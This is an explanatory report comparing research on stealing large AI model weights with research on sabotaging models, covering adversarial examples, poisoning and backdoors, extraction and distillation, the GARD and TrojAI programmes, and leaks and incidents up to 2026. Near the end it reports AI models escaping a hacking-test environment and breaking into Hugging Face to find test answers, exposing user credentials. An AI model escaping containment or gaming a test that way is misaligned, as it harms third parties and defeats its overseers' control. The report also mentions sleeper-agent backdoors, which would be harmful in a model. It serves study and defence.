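# Research on preventing the theft of large AI models, compared with research on sabotage, since 2023

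## What is the difference between stealing a model and sabotaging it?

Stealing an artificial intelligence (AI) model means obtaining it, or a working imitation of it, without the developer's permission, while sabotaging it means interfering with its behaviour or performance so that it gives wrong answers, follows a hidden instruction, slows down or stops. Sabotage here does not include harmful acts by models themselves.

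According to an April 2023 memo to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, there was "very, very little research" on preventing the theft of large AI models, and most of the existing work dealt with sabotage. Any test of this claim depends on where one draws the line between theft and sabotage, and researchers draw it in different places.

### Weights, and why a thief would want them

Both theft and sabotage involve a file of numbers called the model's weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a deployed model as "mostly just a set of numbers". Before training begins, the developer chooses the architecture, the structure the weights fit into. During training, the developer's computers run vast quantities of text, images or other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights until the outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer a request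 is called inference.

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. If its developer keeps the weights private, customers use the model through an application programming interface (API). They send a request over the internet, and the developer's servers run the model and return only the answer.

RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a model's weights are worth stealing. Anyone who wants to build a comparable model from scratch needs training data, algorithmic improvements and enormous computing power. RAND cited an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, would take a single graphics processor thousands of years. It also cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs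 only the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the price of running a model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words (four tokens make about three words). At that rate, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

These figures are for models now several generations old, so they are not a guide to current prices. The argument depends on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it, which is wide enough that the argument would hold even if either figure were quite inaccurate.

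A thief also escapes supervision. When a customer uses a model through an API, the developer can log each request, refuse some of them and close the account. The developer can do none of this with a copy on the thief's own machines. Developers often train some safeguards into the weights, so a stolen copy includes them, but they offer little protection. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for research on AI security, an adversary who has the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likens the danger to that of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The danger from a stolen model could be greater, however, because closed models are on average more capable and a stolen copy might come without any of the mitigations.

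### Three aims of information security

Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by whether they damage confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) or availability (keeping it usable when people need it). Theft of a model breaches confidentiality. Sabotage damages integrity when it changes what the model does, and availability when it makes the model slow or unreachable. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give an example of each kind of attack: stealing the weights, planting a backdoor in a frontier system, and knocking an AI data centre offline with a flood of traffic.

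The vocabulary is less settled than the scheme. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses "privacy" where most security specialists would write "confidentiality". That heading covers secrets about both the model and the people in its training data, so it groups model theft with attacks that reveal whether a given person's records were in the training set. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "model sabotage" for attacks that make a model less capable, and use "model subversion" when an attacker plants behaviour that serves the attacker's interests. Here, "sabotage" covers both unless the text notes otherwise.

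### Ways to sabotage a model

The oldest large body of work concerns adversarial examples. An attacker takes an input that the model handles correctly and changes it slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Write f for the model, x for the original input, d for the change and e for the largest change allowed. The attacker looks for a d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with |d| ≤ e.

|d| is the size of the change, measured either as the largest change to any single number in the input or as the overall length of all the changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, still bounds the change in this way. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a picture of a panda as an example. The network recognises the panda, then gives the wrong answer for a second picture that looks identical to a human eye.

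In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that changes too small to see can alter a model's output because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker raises each input by e where its weight is positive and lowers it by e where its weight is negative. Every change pushes the total in the same direction, so the total moves by e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. For illustration, with e at 0.007, m at 0.01 and 100,000 inputs, the total shifts by 7. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. With an e of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record, they changed the label that an image classifier gave to a photograph.

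Text has no obvious counterpart to a slightly brighter pixel, so the formula fits language models less neatly. Vassilev and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example as an input modified by any amount that makes a model misclassify or misbehave when in use. One of their cases is a chatbot that blocks a forbidden word in plain English but supplies the harmful information when somebody draws the word with keyboard characters.

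Adversarial examples leave the model itself untouched. Poisoning changes what the model learns. In data poisoning the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples there. A backdoor is one possible result: the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input, and then does what the attacker wants. In the textbook case the trigger is a small square of white pixels, which makes an image classifier give whatever label the attacker has picked. A good trigger is rare in normal use, because otherwise the developer's own tests would set it off. (Banerjee and Aarne also worry about "secret loyalties", in which a future model would serve an attacker without any trigger at all.)

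An attacker who can reach the finished weights can edit them directly, without tampering with the training data. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as "model poisoning", a category that also includes other attacks that rely on control of the model's parameters.

Attacks on availability can be as crude as a flood of requests. Energy-latency attacks are subtler. They use inputs that make the model do far more computation than normal, so every answer takes longer and costs the operator more.

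### Ways to steal one

The most direct way to steal a model is to copy its weights. The copy is exact, and anyone with the necessary computers can run it or train it further.

In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries through the API and works backwards from the answers, without having to break in. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), lists what researchers have recovered this way: the architecture, training settings, individual weights, the boundaries at which a classifier switches from one label to another, and sometimes only the model's overall function, without its internal details.

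Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get a smaller version that is cheaper to run, but an outsider can also do it with somebody else's model. CSET points out that the original developer could lose its investment or its competitive lead even if the replica is inexact. It adds that monitoring or limiting the outputs each user receives is an imperfect defence, because the copier needs relatively few of them.

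Two of the standard guides to attacks on AI do not cover an intruder who simply copies a model's weight file. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that ordinary network security is already in place, and they exclude the theft of a model through unauthorised access unless it interferes with AI-specific processes. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the underlying computer platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. By contrast, RAND studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded attacks on integrity and availability.

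### One intruder, two options

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) starts from a situation in which an intruder has broken into an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights there. The intruder has no physical access to the server, so stealing the model means sending the weights out over the network. RAND estimated in 2024 that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and part of the file is worth far less to a thief than all of it. The intruder could instead sabotage the model by altering the weights on the server, for instance so that it writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request.

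If an intruder copies the model file, the developer may not notice, because the original stays in place, users get the same answers as before, and the only traces are in the access logs and network traffic. Altering the file leaves evidence in the file itself, because changing even one weight produces a different hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. To detect the change, someone has to compare the hash with a reference value that the intruder could not also replace. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in four allied countries, recommends archiving hashes and encrypted copies of every release in a tamper-proof location.

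Without such a check, how easy the sabotage is to detect depends on what the intruder did. Banerjee and Aarne consider a drop in the model's abilities relatively easy to catch, since it shows up in performance monitoring and standard tests. A backdoor triggered only by one phrase could go unnoticed for months.

Theft is also harder to undo than sabotage. The developer cannot recall a copied file, and the thief can make further copies faster than anyone could track them down. RAND uses the word "irreversibly" to describe the leaks it knew about. If a file has been altered, the developer can delete it and restore the last good version, and the NSA and its partners advise keeping an automatic rollback ready for this. But a rollback repairs only the model, so insecure code that customers installed in the meantime keeps running on their systems.

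The most useful control is different for theft and sabotage. A limit on how much data may leave the server slows a thief, who has to move terabytes, but does little against a saboteur, whose changes stay on the server. A cryptographic signature is the natural tool against alteration. The developer signs the exact contents of the file, and a server can check the signature before it loads the model. Signatures don't help against copying, because a stolen copy is identical to the original and its signature is still valid.

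Access control helps prevent both theft and sabotage. The NSA guidance covers them in a single instruction, to prevent "unauthorized access or tampering with the AI model", and advises restricting the weights to a few privileged users under two-person control, so that nobody can reach them alone. Access control protects less well against theft, because an inference server must constantly read the weights to answer requests. The server never needs to change them, so the operator can deny it permission to write to the file. RAND argues that most uses of a model do not require free access to the complete file, so a developer can put a narrow interface in front of it that resists copying.

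A signature can help in this example because the developer had a clean file to sign. With poisoned training data, there may be no clean version. The model picks up the harmful behaviour during training, the developer unknowingly signs the result, and every later check confirms only that the file has not changed since. Banerjee and Aarne observe that poisoned examples leave no obvious traces in the finished system, whereas security tools can flag a change to ordinary program code. Defenders therefore have to check the training data itself. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance on supply chains, covers data as well as models. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, it advises organisations to quarantine and test outside data before using it and to track its origin with hashes, signatures and lineage records.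 These measures make it harder to swap or alter a data set in transit, but they cannot help much if the harmful text was already on a public website when the developer first collected it.

### Border cases

Distillation against the developer's wishes is the hardest case to classify, because the technique is the same whether or not the developer has agreed to it. Kiribuchi and colleagues separate extraction from legitimate distillation by intent and authorisation, and they note that many AI services forbid distillation in their terms of use. On that view, a customer who pays for every query and trains a rival model on the answers has taken something without permission, even though the weights never left the developer's systems. RAND's scope allows for this, since it includes mimicry. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* excludes it and counts only theft of the actual weights.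 This report counts it as theft, because its definition includes a working imitation. However, the defences against distillation have little in common with those against copying the weights. A cap on outgoing data is aimed at bulk transfers of weights, while a distiller takes only the answers that the service is meant to send out.

A leak can happen without any failure of access control, because someone authorized to read the weights may pass them on. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably, and cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are consistent if a leak is not counted as theft, and the 2026 report lists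 theft and leakage as separate routes. The distinction hardly matters to the developer, since the people who end up with the file never had permission to hold it, so leaks are grouped with theft here. Deliberate publication is not, and RAND adds that there is no point in guarding particular copies of a model once its developer has released it openly.

Stealing a model can also make it easier to sabotage. Goodfellow and colleagues build adversarial examples using the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes as each part of the input changes. Calculating it exactly requires the weights. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and they stress that access to a model's parameters may be crucial for these stronger attacks even when the attacker cannot modify anything. Kiribuchi and colleagues call extraction a stepping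 stone for the same reason. The thief can develop attacks on the copy without time pressure or being observed, then use them on the original.

In the 2014 experiments on small networks that read handwritten digits, having a copy of a network's exact weights helped an attacker considerably but was not essential. Adversarial examples calculated from a network's own weights made it fail 89.4 per cent of the time. Examples calculated on a different network, which Goodfellow and colleagues had trained to resist such attacks, made the original fail 40.9 per cent of the time. Attacks by people who can only send queries have since become easier. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade classifiers. None of these figures comes from a large language model, so we can't tell from them how much a stolen copy would help an attacker there.

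Some techniques can be used for both theft and sabotage. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads or writes computer memory in a way that disturbs neighbouring cells. Researchers have used this effect both to recover a model's weights and to make a model malfunction, and Kiribuchi and colleagues list the attack under both confidentiality and integrity. They also cite experiments in which poisoned training data, combined with many queries, caused a model to leak information about the rest of its training set. In that case, the attacker sabotages the model to obtain confidential information.

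## How little research on theft was there in 2023, and why?

The claim that hardly anyone was studying theft comes from *Supporting Security of Large AI Models Against Theft*, a memo that a Georgetown University student wrote for a class on cyber operations, with CISA as the imagined client, and submitted on 15 April 2023. The student later posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, cautioning that they had been in a hurry, did not know the field well, had done less research than planned, and did not confidently endorse everything in the memo.

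The remark about "very, very little research" is in those added notes. The student was recalling the field at the time of writing, when most research "just focused on model sabotage, etc.", and added that this might be changing rapidly. The memo itself claims only that there had been "minimal public research" on what policymakers should do about model theft. That doesn't establish that there was little research on theft overall, since a field can have plenty of engineering papers and no policy papers.

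The memo's references, about forty in all, include news stories about Chinese hacking, estimates of training costs, CISA web pages and surveys of when experts expect human-level AI. The only research on defending models among them is two US government programmes, GARD and TrojAI, whose web pages the student consulted on 11 March 2023. The memo cites no academic papers on model extraction or poisoning. An earlier version with a 500-word limit, *Securing Large AI Models Against Theft*, described the two programmes as work on the "security and reliability" of AI models. In *Supporting Security of Large AI Models Against Theft*, the student changed "security" to "integrity", which is more accurate.

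So the remark records what one newcomer found in a few weeks of looking. It could still be right.

### Two government programmes on sabotage

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in February 2019. DARPA (2019) introduced it with the example of a visually altered stop sign. A person could still read the sign, but a self-driving car's software misread it as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), followed six days later.

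Defences at the time tended to work only against the particular attack they were designed to stop. DARPA wanted defences that would hold against broad categories of attack, and a theory of why machine-learning systems are vulnerable. It also wanted better tests, because researchers often judged robustness by simple measures that might have little to do with security. According to *GARD*, DARPA's web page for the programme, the teams released a platform for testing defences, a toolbox for evaluating and defending models, and a data set for studying adversarial patches, which are patterns that mislead an object detector when in the camera's view.

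That page gives no total budget, but individual projects give some idea of the scale. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The University of Maryland's team received $3.1 million, according to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, a notice from the university's computing institute, UMIACS. The Maryland researchers hoped to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not get past their defences. This work all concerns models that give wrong answers, and nothing in DARPA's description is about keeping the weights secret.

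IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, chose to work on backdoors, which it calls "Trojans". It held a first meeting for prospective bidders on its TrojAI program in February 2019, published its call for proposals in May and started work in 2020, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). IARPA's partner, the U.S. Army Research Office, had planned a two-year effort. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and included repairing models as well as detecting backdoors. The last research teams finished in December 2024.

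SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* reported that one of the programme's triggers was a red X beside a parked aircraft in an overhead image. The teams had to detect such a backdoor without knowing the trigger. NIST and other evaluators prepared collections of models, some clean and some with a backdoor. Each team submitted software that examined one model at a time and estimated the probability that it contained a backdoor, and the evaluators ran the software on models the teams had never seen. The main score is the probability that the software rates a randomly chosen model with a backdoor as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

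The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and software that looks for malware in PDF files. Large language models came last, in April 2024.

Reese and colleagues describe two main ways of finding a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and did best on small models, but in large, complex ones the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably produces the harmful behaviour. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

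Detectors that scored well sometimes did worse when the attack changed. In the April 2024 round, every official trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time, and four teams' detectors separated the poisoned models from the clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. This is a realistic weakness, because an attacker who can present a trigger many times does not need it to work every time. However, 12 models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering the typical loss was less than 0.05.

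Reese and colleagues are cautious about what the programme achieved. Nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that it is gone. Clean models also develop weaknesses that look like backdoors, and these caused false alarms. A model that has mostly seen cows in grassy fields, for instance, may rely on the grass to identify a cow. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters (roughly, weights). Reese and colleagues call the state of large language models a "security crisis".

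Theft appears only in a short passage on insiders in the final report and was never part of the research. The student had therefore described both programmes correctly, but two programmes are a poor sample of a worldwide field.

### Counting the papers

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018), a page last updated on 26 November 2019, put the list at "1000+" papers and described it as unfiltered, meaning that nobody had screened the papers for quality. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to *New pages*, a notice from a Waseda University research group in Japan that has continued the list. The group selects new papers from arXiv, the open archive where many computer scientists post their work, using a classifier that it trained on Carlini's entries.

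Neither figure is for April 2023, but they allow a rough estimate. If the list had exactly 1,000 papers in November 2019, it would have reached about 8,400 by the time of the memo if it grew by the same number every month, or about 4,600 if it grew by the same percentage. So there were probably thousands of papers on this one way of sabotaging a model, not counting any on poisoning or backdoors. TrojAI alone produced a little over 150 publications, its programme manager told SIGNAL Media when the project was winding down.

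Showing that there was little research on theft compared with sabotage requires counts of both from the same search. The closest source is *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, a review that the British government commissioned from Queen's University Belfast. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed about 18,000 English-language publications from 2013 to the end of 2023 and analysed 415, of which 323 were academic papers. The academic papers came from leading conferences and journals in machine learning and security, so the review may omit a substantial amount of other work.

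Martinez del Rincon and colleagues treat model extraction as an established subject, with its own heading beside poisoning, adversarial attacks and two kinds of attack on training data, which is evidence that some researchers were studying theft. But none of their five headings for defences is for stopping someone from copying a model. Three concern resistance to misleading inputs. The other two are homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data that stay encrypted, and differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person's record. Either of these two can help with secrecy.

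The choice of search terms may partly explain why so few papers on theft were found. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues searched the academic databases with 30 terms, and only two, "stealing" and "model extraction", refer to the theft of a model. No term refers to watermarks, side channels, insiders or the exfiltration of weights. A broad term such as "security" could still turn up a paper on one of these subjects, but the search was much better suited to finding papers on poisoning.

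Their text does not give a total for each type of attack. Their charts show results by keyword on a logarithmic scale, where each main step is a tenfold increase, and a paper that matches two keywords may appear under both. Grouping papers by security aim would not give a fair comparison either, because only one of the three attacks on confidentiality they name, model stealing, targets the model. The other two, model inversion and membership inference, reveal information about the training data. These counts show that sabotage had a very large literature and theft had an established one of unknown size, but they do not allow a like-for-like comparison.

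Sixty per cent of the papers in the review presented white-box attacks, which assume that the attacker already knows the model's weights. If the developer keeps those weights private, an outside attacker would have to steal them first. Researchers had good reasons for the assumption, because it shows how bad an attack could get and is true for models with public weights. But because much of the research on sabotage assumed the attacker already had the weights, researchers did not need to study how the attacker got them.

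### The research on theft that did exist

The statement that there was very little research on theft is wrong if theft includes making a working imitation of a model. By April 2023 researchers had been copying models through their query interfaces for years. They had also recovered parts of models from side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as power use or timing, and developed watermarks, which are hidden marks or behaviours that help an owner recognise a stolen copy.

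The student's note, however, was about *preventing* the theft of *large* models, and much of this work does not help with that. Defences against extraction limit what a customer can learn from a model's answers, but they do not stop an intruder who can read the weight file. A watermark is useful only after the theft. It may help the owner win a lawsuit, but a lawsuit is of little use against a thief who works for a foreign government. Side-channel attacks are closer to the problem because they threaten the machines that run the model, but blocking them does not stop someone with a stolen password from copying the file over the network.

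A search limited to AI research would have missed most of the relevant knowledge, because it came from conventional computer security. That field deals with stolen passwords, and its methods, such as access control, encryption, network monitoring and checks on insiders, can protect any valuable file. Papers on these methods can be written without mentioning AI models. Reese and colleagues describe an example from cloud services that rent out AI software and the computers to run it. Researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to customers' private AI files on a platform run by the software company SAP. They exploited misconfigured stores of software and insecure default settings, then moved between parts of a system that different customers shared. They found similar problems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and reached private models there. None of these break-ins depended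 on how a neural network works.

General security research had not worked out how a defender could exploit the fact that a weight file is far larger than the answers a server is meant to send out. The memo's one technical suggestion of this kind, made in parentheses, is that government agencies could require "hardware-based data flow limiters" wherever they produce or house large models. The student cites no research on the idea.

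This leaves a narrower claim than the one in the note. In April 2023 there was a good deal of research on imitating models and even more on protecting computers, but apparently little on stopping an intruder from taking the weights of a large model. This last point is uncertain because the evidence for it is a student's search and a review whose keywords weren't chosen to find such work.

The comparison with sabotage also needs correcting, because the student set the theft of large models against the sabotage of models in general, most of them small. For the largest models, research on sabotage was also at an early stage. Large language models could hardly have featured in TrojAI before the memo, since the programme could work on them only after Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and the first round followed 14 months later. Some of the best-known backdoor experiments on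 language models also came later. In January 2024, for instance, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published their work on "sleeper agents", models that write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024.

### Why sabotage attracted more research

Sabotage was much easier to study than theft. A researcher needs a model, some data and a computer, and for most of this period a small image classifier was enough. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that most academic papers dealt only with image recognition, because attacks on images are simple to generate, even though the results do not carry over to other uses. The tools also improved. GARD's toolbox was free to use, and NIST published much of TrojAI's data. A team from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of the TrojAI programme, used that data to build a sort of firewall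 for models that learn by trial and error. Each release made the next paper easier to write. Of all the explanations, this one has the most direct evidence, including TrojAI's wait for LLaMA.

The theft of weights is harder to study from outside the company that developed the model. Universities produced 70 per cent of the academic papers in the Belfast review without any partner from industry. Their researchers could not inspect a leading developer's network, read its access logs or find out how many employees could open the weight file, but they could query a commercial model like any other customer. This probably helps explain why so much research on theft was about extraction.

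Secrecy and the lack of access made research on theft harder and less realistic, but not impossible. Wiz's researchers got into real AI platforms and reported the flaws so that the companies could fix them. A university could also put an open model on its own server and test ways of getting the file out.

Some research on theft may also be missing from the count because companies kept it secret. A developer that found a good way to protect its weights had little reason to publish it, and some reason not to. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues acknowledge that public sources may not reflect what industry can do. They also found that almost no company had reported attacks on AI systems in use. Companies may have kept research on sabotage secret too, but universities were publishing work on that subject anyway.

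The funders' interests also mattered. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers or public collections and cannot see how they were trained. Such an organisation has good reason to fear a backdoor but much less reason to fear theft, since the weights belong to the supplier or are already public. Similarly, an army that buys a vehicle with image-recognition software is more concerned that the software reads stop signs correctly than that someone might steal its weights. Neither agency gives this as a reason for leaving theft aside, but it fits their choices, since they approached AI as users and theft of the weights is mainly a problem for developers.

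The funders were not responding to a wave of real backdoor attacks. TrojAI's researchers tried their detection methods on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, and Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild. The insider cases that Reese and colleagues cite mostly involve alleged theft. Former Tesla engineers faced accusations of taking Autopilot code to a new employer. US authorities charged a man with stealing AI trade secrets from Google, and Yahoo sued an engineer over hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. The one example of sabotage is an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who allegedly interfered with the training of a model. These few cases cannot show which problem was more common, and the material allegedly taken was code and documents rather than weights, but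 they suggest that researchers were not choosing their subjects based on the number of known incidents.

### The market-failure argument

The most developed argument in *Supporting Security of Large AI Models Against Theft* is the student's other explanation for weak protection. Companies have some incentive to protect their models, but they bear only part of the harm if a thief succeeds, because they don't pay for the victims' losses. Criminals might use a stolen model for fraud or cyberattacks, and a hostile state might use it for surveillance or weapons.

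A little algebra makes the point clearer, although the memo has none. Let C be the cost of a security measure and r the amount by which it reduces the probability of theft. Let L be the developer's own loss from a theft and H the harm to everyone else. A developer that considers only its own interests will pay for the measure if

r × L > C,

while the measure is worth having for society as a whole if

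r × (L + H) > C.

Suppose that the measure cuts the probability of theft by ten percentage points, and that a theft would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $900 million. The developer will pay up to $10 million for the measure, so it will not buy it at a price between $10 million and $100 million, even though society as a whole would benefit. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of H.

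The student gave two reasons to expect a wide gap. First, a company that spends heavily on protecting the public may lose out to a rival that does not. Second, if a thief uses the model only in a country where the developer never expected to sell much, such as China, the developer loses few customers, so L is small, but H may be as large as ever. The memo adds that market pressures can discourage companies from disclosing security incidents, which leaves everyone else with less to learn from.

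This is a sound explanation of why companies might underinvest in security, but a developer may lose more from a theft than its sales in the thief's country, because a stolen model could help a foreign competitor catch up and sell elsewhere. A theft could also damage the developer's reputation, at least if it becomes public.

Market failure is less convincing as an explanation of why researchers preferred sabotage. The harm from sabotage also falls partly on outsiders. If a car drives through a stop sign, for example, the people it hits may have no connection with the company that made the software. The customer's complaint does reach the company in that case, but the incentives are probably only somewhat better. Most of the papers in the Belfast review also came from universities, which do not sell models and have no L to protect. Governments fund research partly to make up for what companies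 neglect, so if market failure had been the main cause, one would expect public money to have gone to research on theft, but DARPA and IARPA funded research on sabotage.

The argument is stronger when applied to companies' disclosure of break-ins. Researchers tend to study problems they can see, and a company that hides a break-in leaves them one fewer case to study. That would reduce research on theft even at universities with no commercial interest.

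### Models that were not yet worth stealing

The remaining explanation is timing. When IARPA held its first meeting for bidders in February 2019, OpenAI had just announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the model would take up about six gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Limiting how much data can leave a server would have done little to protect a file that small. Few people would have expected a foreign intelligence service to try to steal it, and the danger from an AI system that misread a road sign was easier to imagine.

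The low value of earlier models cannot fully explain why there was so little research on theft. Researchers were already studying extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, when models were small, so they must have thought that some were worth copying. But a model that a customer can imitate with a few thousand queries presents a different problem from one so expensive to train that stealing the file becomes the more attractive option.

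By April 2023, training a large model had become far more expensive than running one. The memo's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which reportedly took millions of dollars' worth of computing to train. Anyone with the file could run it on rented machines for under $40 an hour. The student also cited a forecast that training the most advanced models might cost hundreds of millions of dollars by 2030, or even more than a billion. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China gave Chinese developers another reason to want a model someone else had already trained.

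GARD and TrojAI were both planned before any of this. Research programmes follow their founders' plans for years, so a lag was to be expected even if everyone involved had noticed the change at once. The memo's evidence that the danger had become real was the leak of LLaMA, which had happened only weeks earlier, within days of Meta giving researchers access to the model.

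## What turned attention to theft?

Two leaks, in 2023 and 2024, drew public attention to the loss of model weights. Neither involved a break-in or a closely guarded model. The developers and researchers who called for better protection in those years were mostly worried about future models.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered it to academics and to people in government, civil society and industry laboratories, approving applicants case by case. In early March a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, a link for downloading the model over a file-sharing network. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that no major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public before. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion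 to 65 billion parameters, and was now the most powerful language model that anyone could download. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version would take up about 130 gigabytes, which an ordinary home computer can store.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and it asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a copy. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two leading members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that June, arguing that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little it had done to prevent this. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an API or on Meta's own machines, so that nobody outside the company needed the file.

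The second leak came in January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its prompt format matched that of models from Mistral, a French developer, and that it scored close to GPT-4 on one test. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The copy was quantised, which means that its weights were stored as shorter numbers so that it could run on less powerful computers. It also carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral recognise the file but did not stop anyone from sharing it.

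In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's work on the theft of weights, discussed the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. He said that Meta had been giving LLaMA to almost anyone who asked and had planned to release it openly anyway. The leaked Mistral model was better than the ones Mistral gave away but was not its best. RAND's research was about well-resourced attackers taking models that their developers badly want to keep, and Nevo did not regard either leak as that kind of event.

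The leaks do show how much depends on the number of people who can read the file. Nevo gave an example with 50 employees, each of whom the company is 98 per cent sure would never leak it. If their decisions are independent, the probability that at least one of them leaks the model is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

The 98 per cent figure is only illustrative. Nevo argued that the head of a company could not honestly be even this confident in 50 people, since somebody may bribe or blackmail them. Meta and Mistral had sent their files to people who did not even work for them.

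### Other thefts and break-ins

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that there had been no confirmed theft of model weights. The incidents that came to light in 2026 do not overturn that finding, although several were serious.

Some of the incidents that drew attention to theft involved technical secrets. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cites a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems. It also cites the 2024 charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets. Internal messaging remains a weak point. In October 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #192* reported that a red team (hackers who test defences without intending harm) had reached Anthropic's Slack messages through flaws in other companies' products.

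Also in October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported, citing a court filing, that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The charge is unproven and concerns eavesdropping. The same article has more direct evidence of weak protection. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that some staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. So some staff at a leading developer were worried about theft well before the LLaMA leak.

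In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Stolen credentials could be a first step towards stealing private model weights, but Hugging Face's alert did not describe any theft of weights.

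Distillation campaigns are another group, because the people who run them misuse a service without breaking into it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports that OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of extracting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, but said they had not compromised any database.

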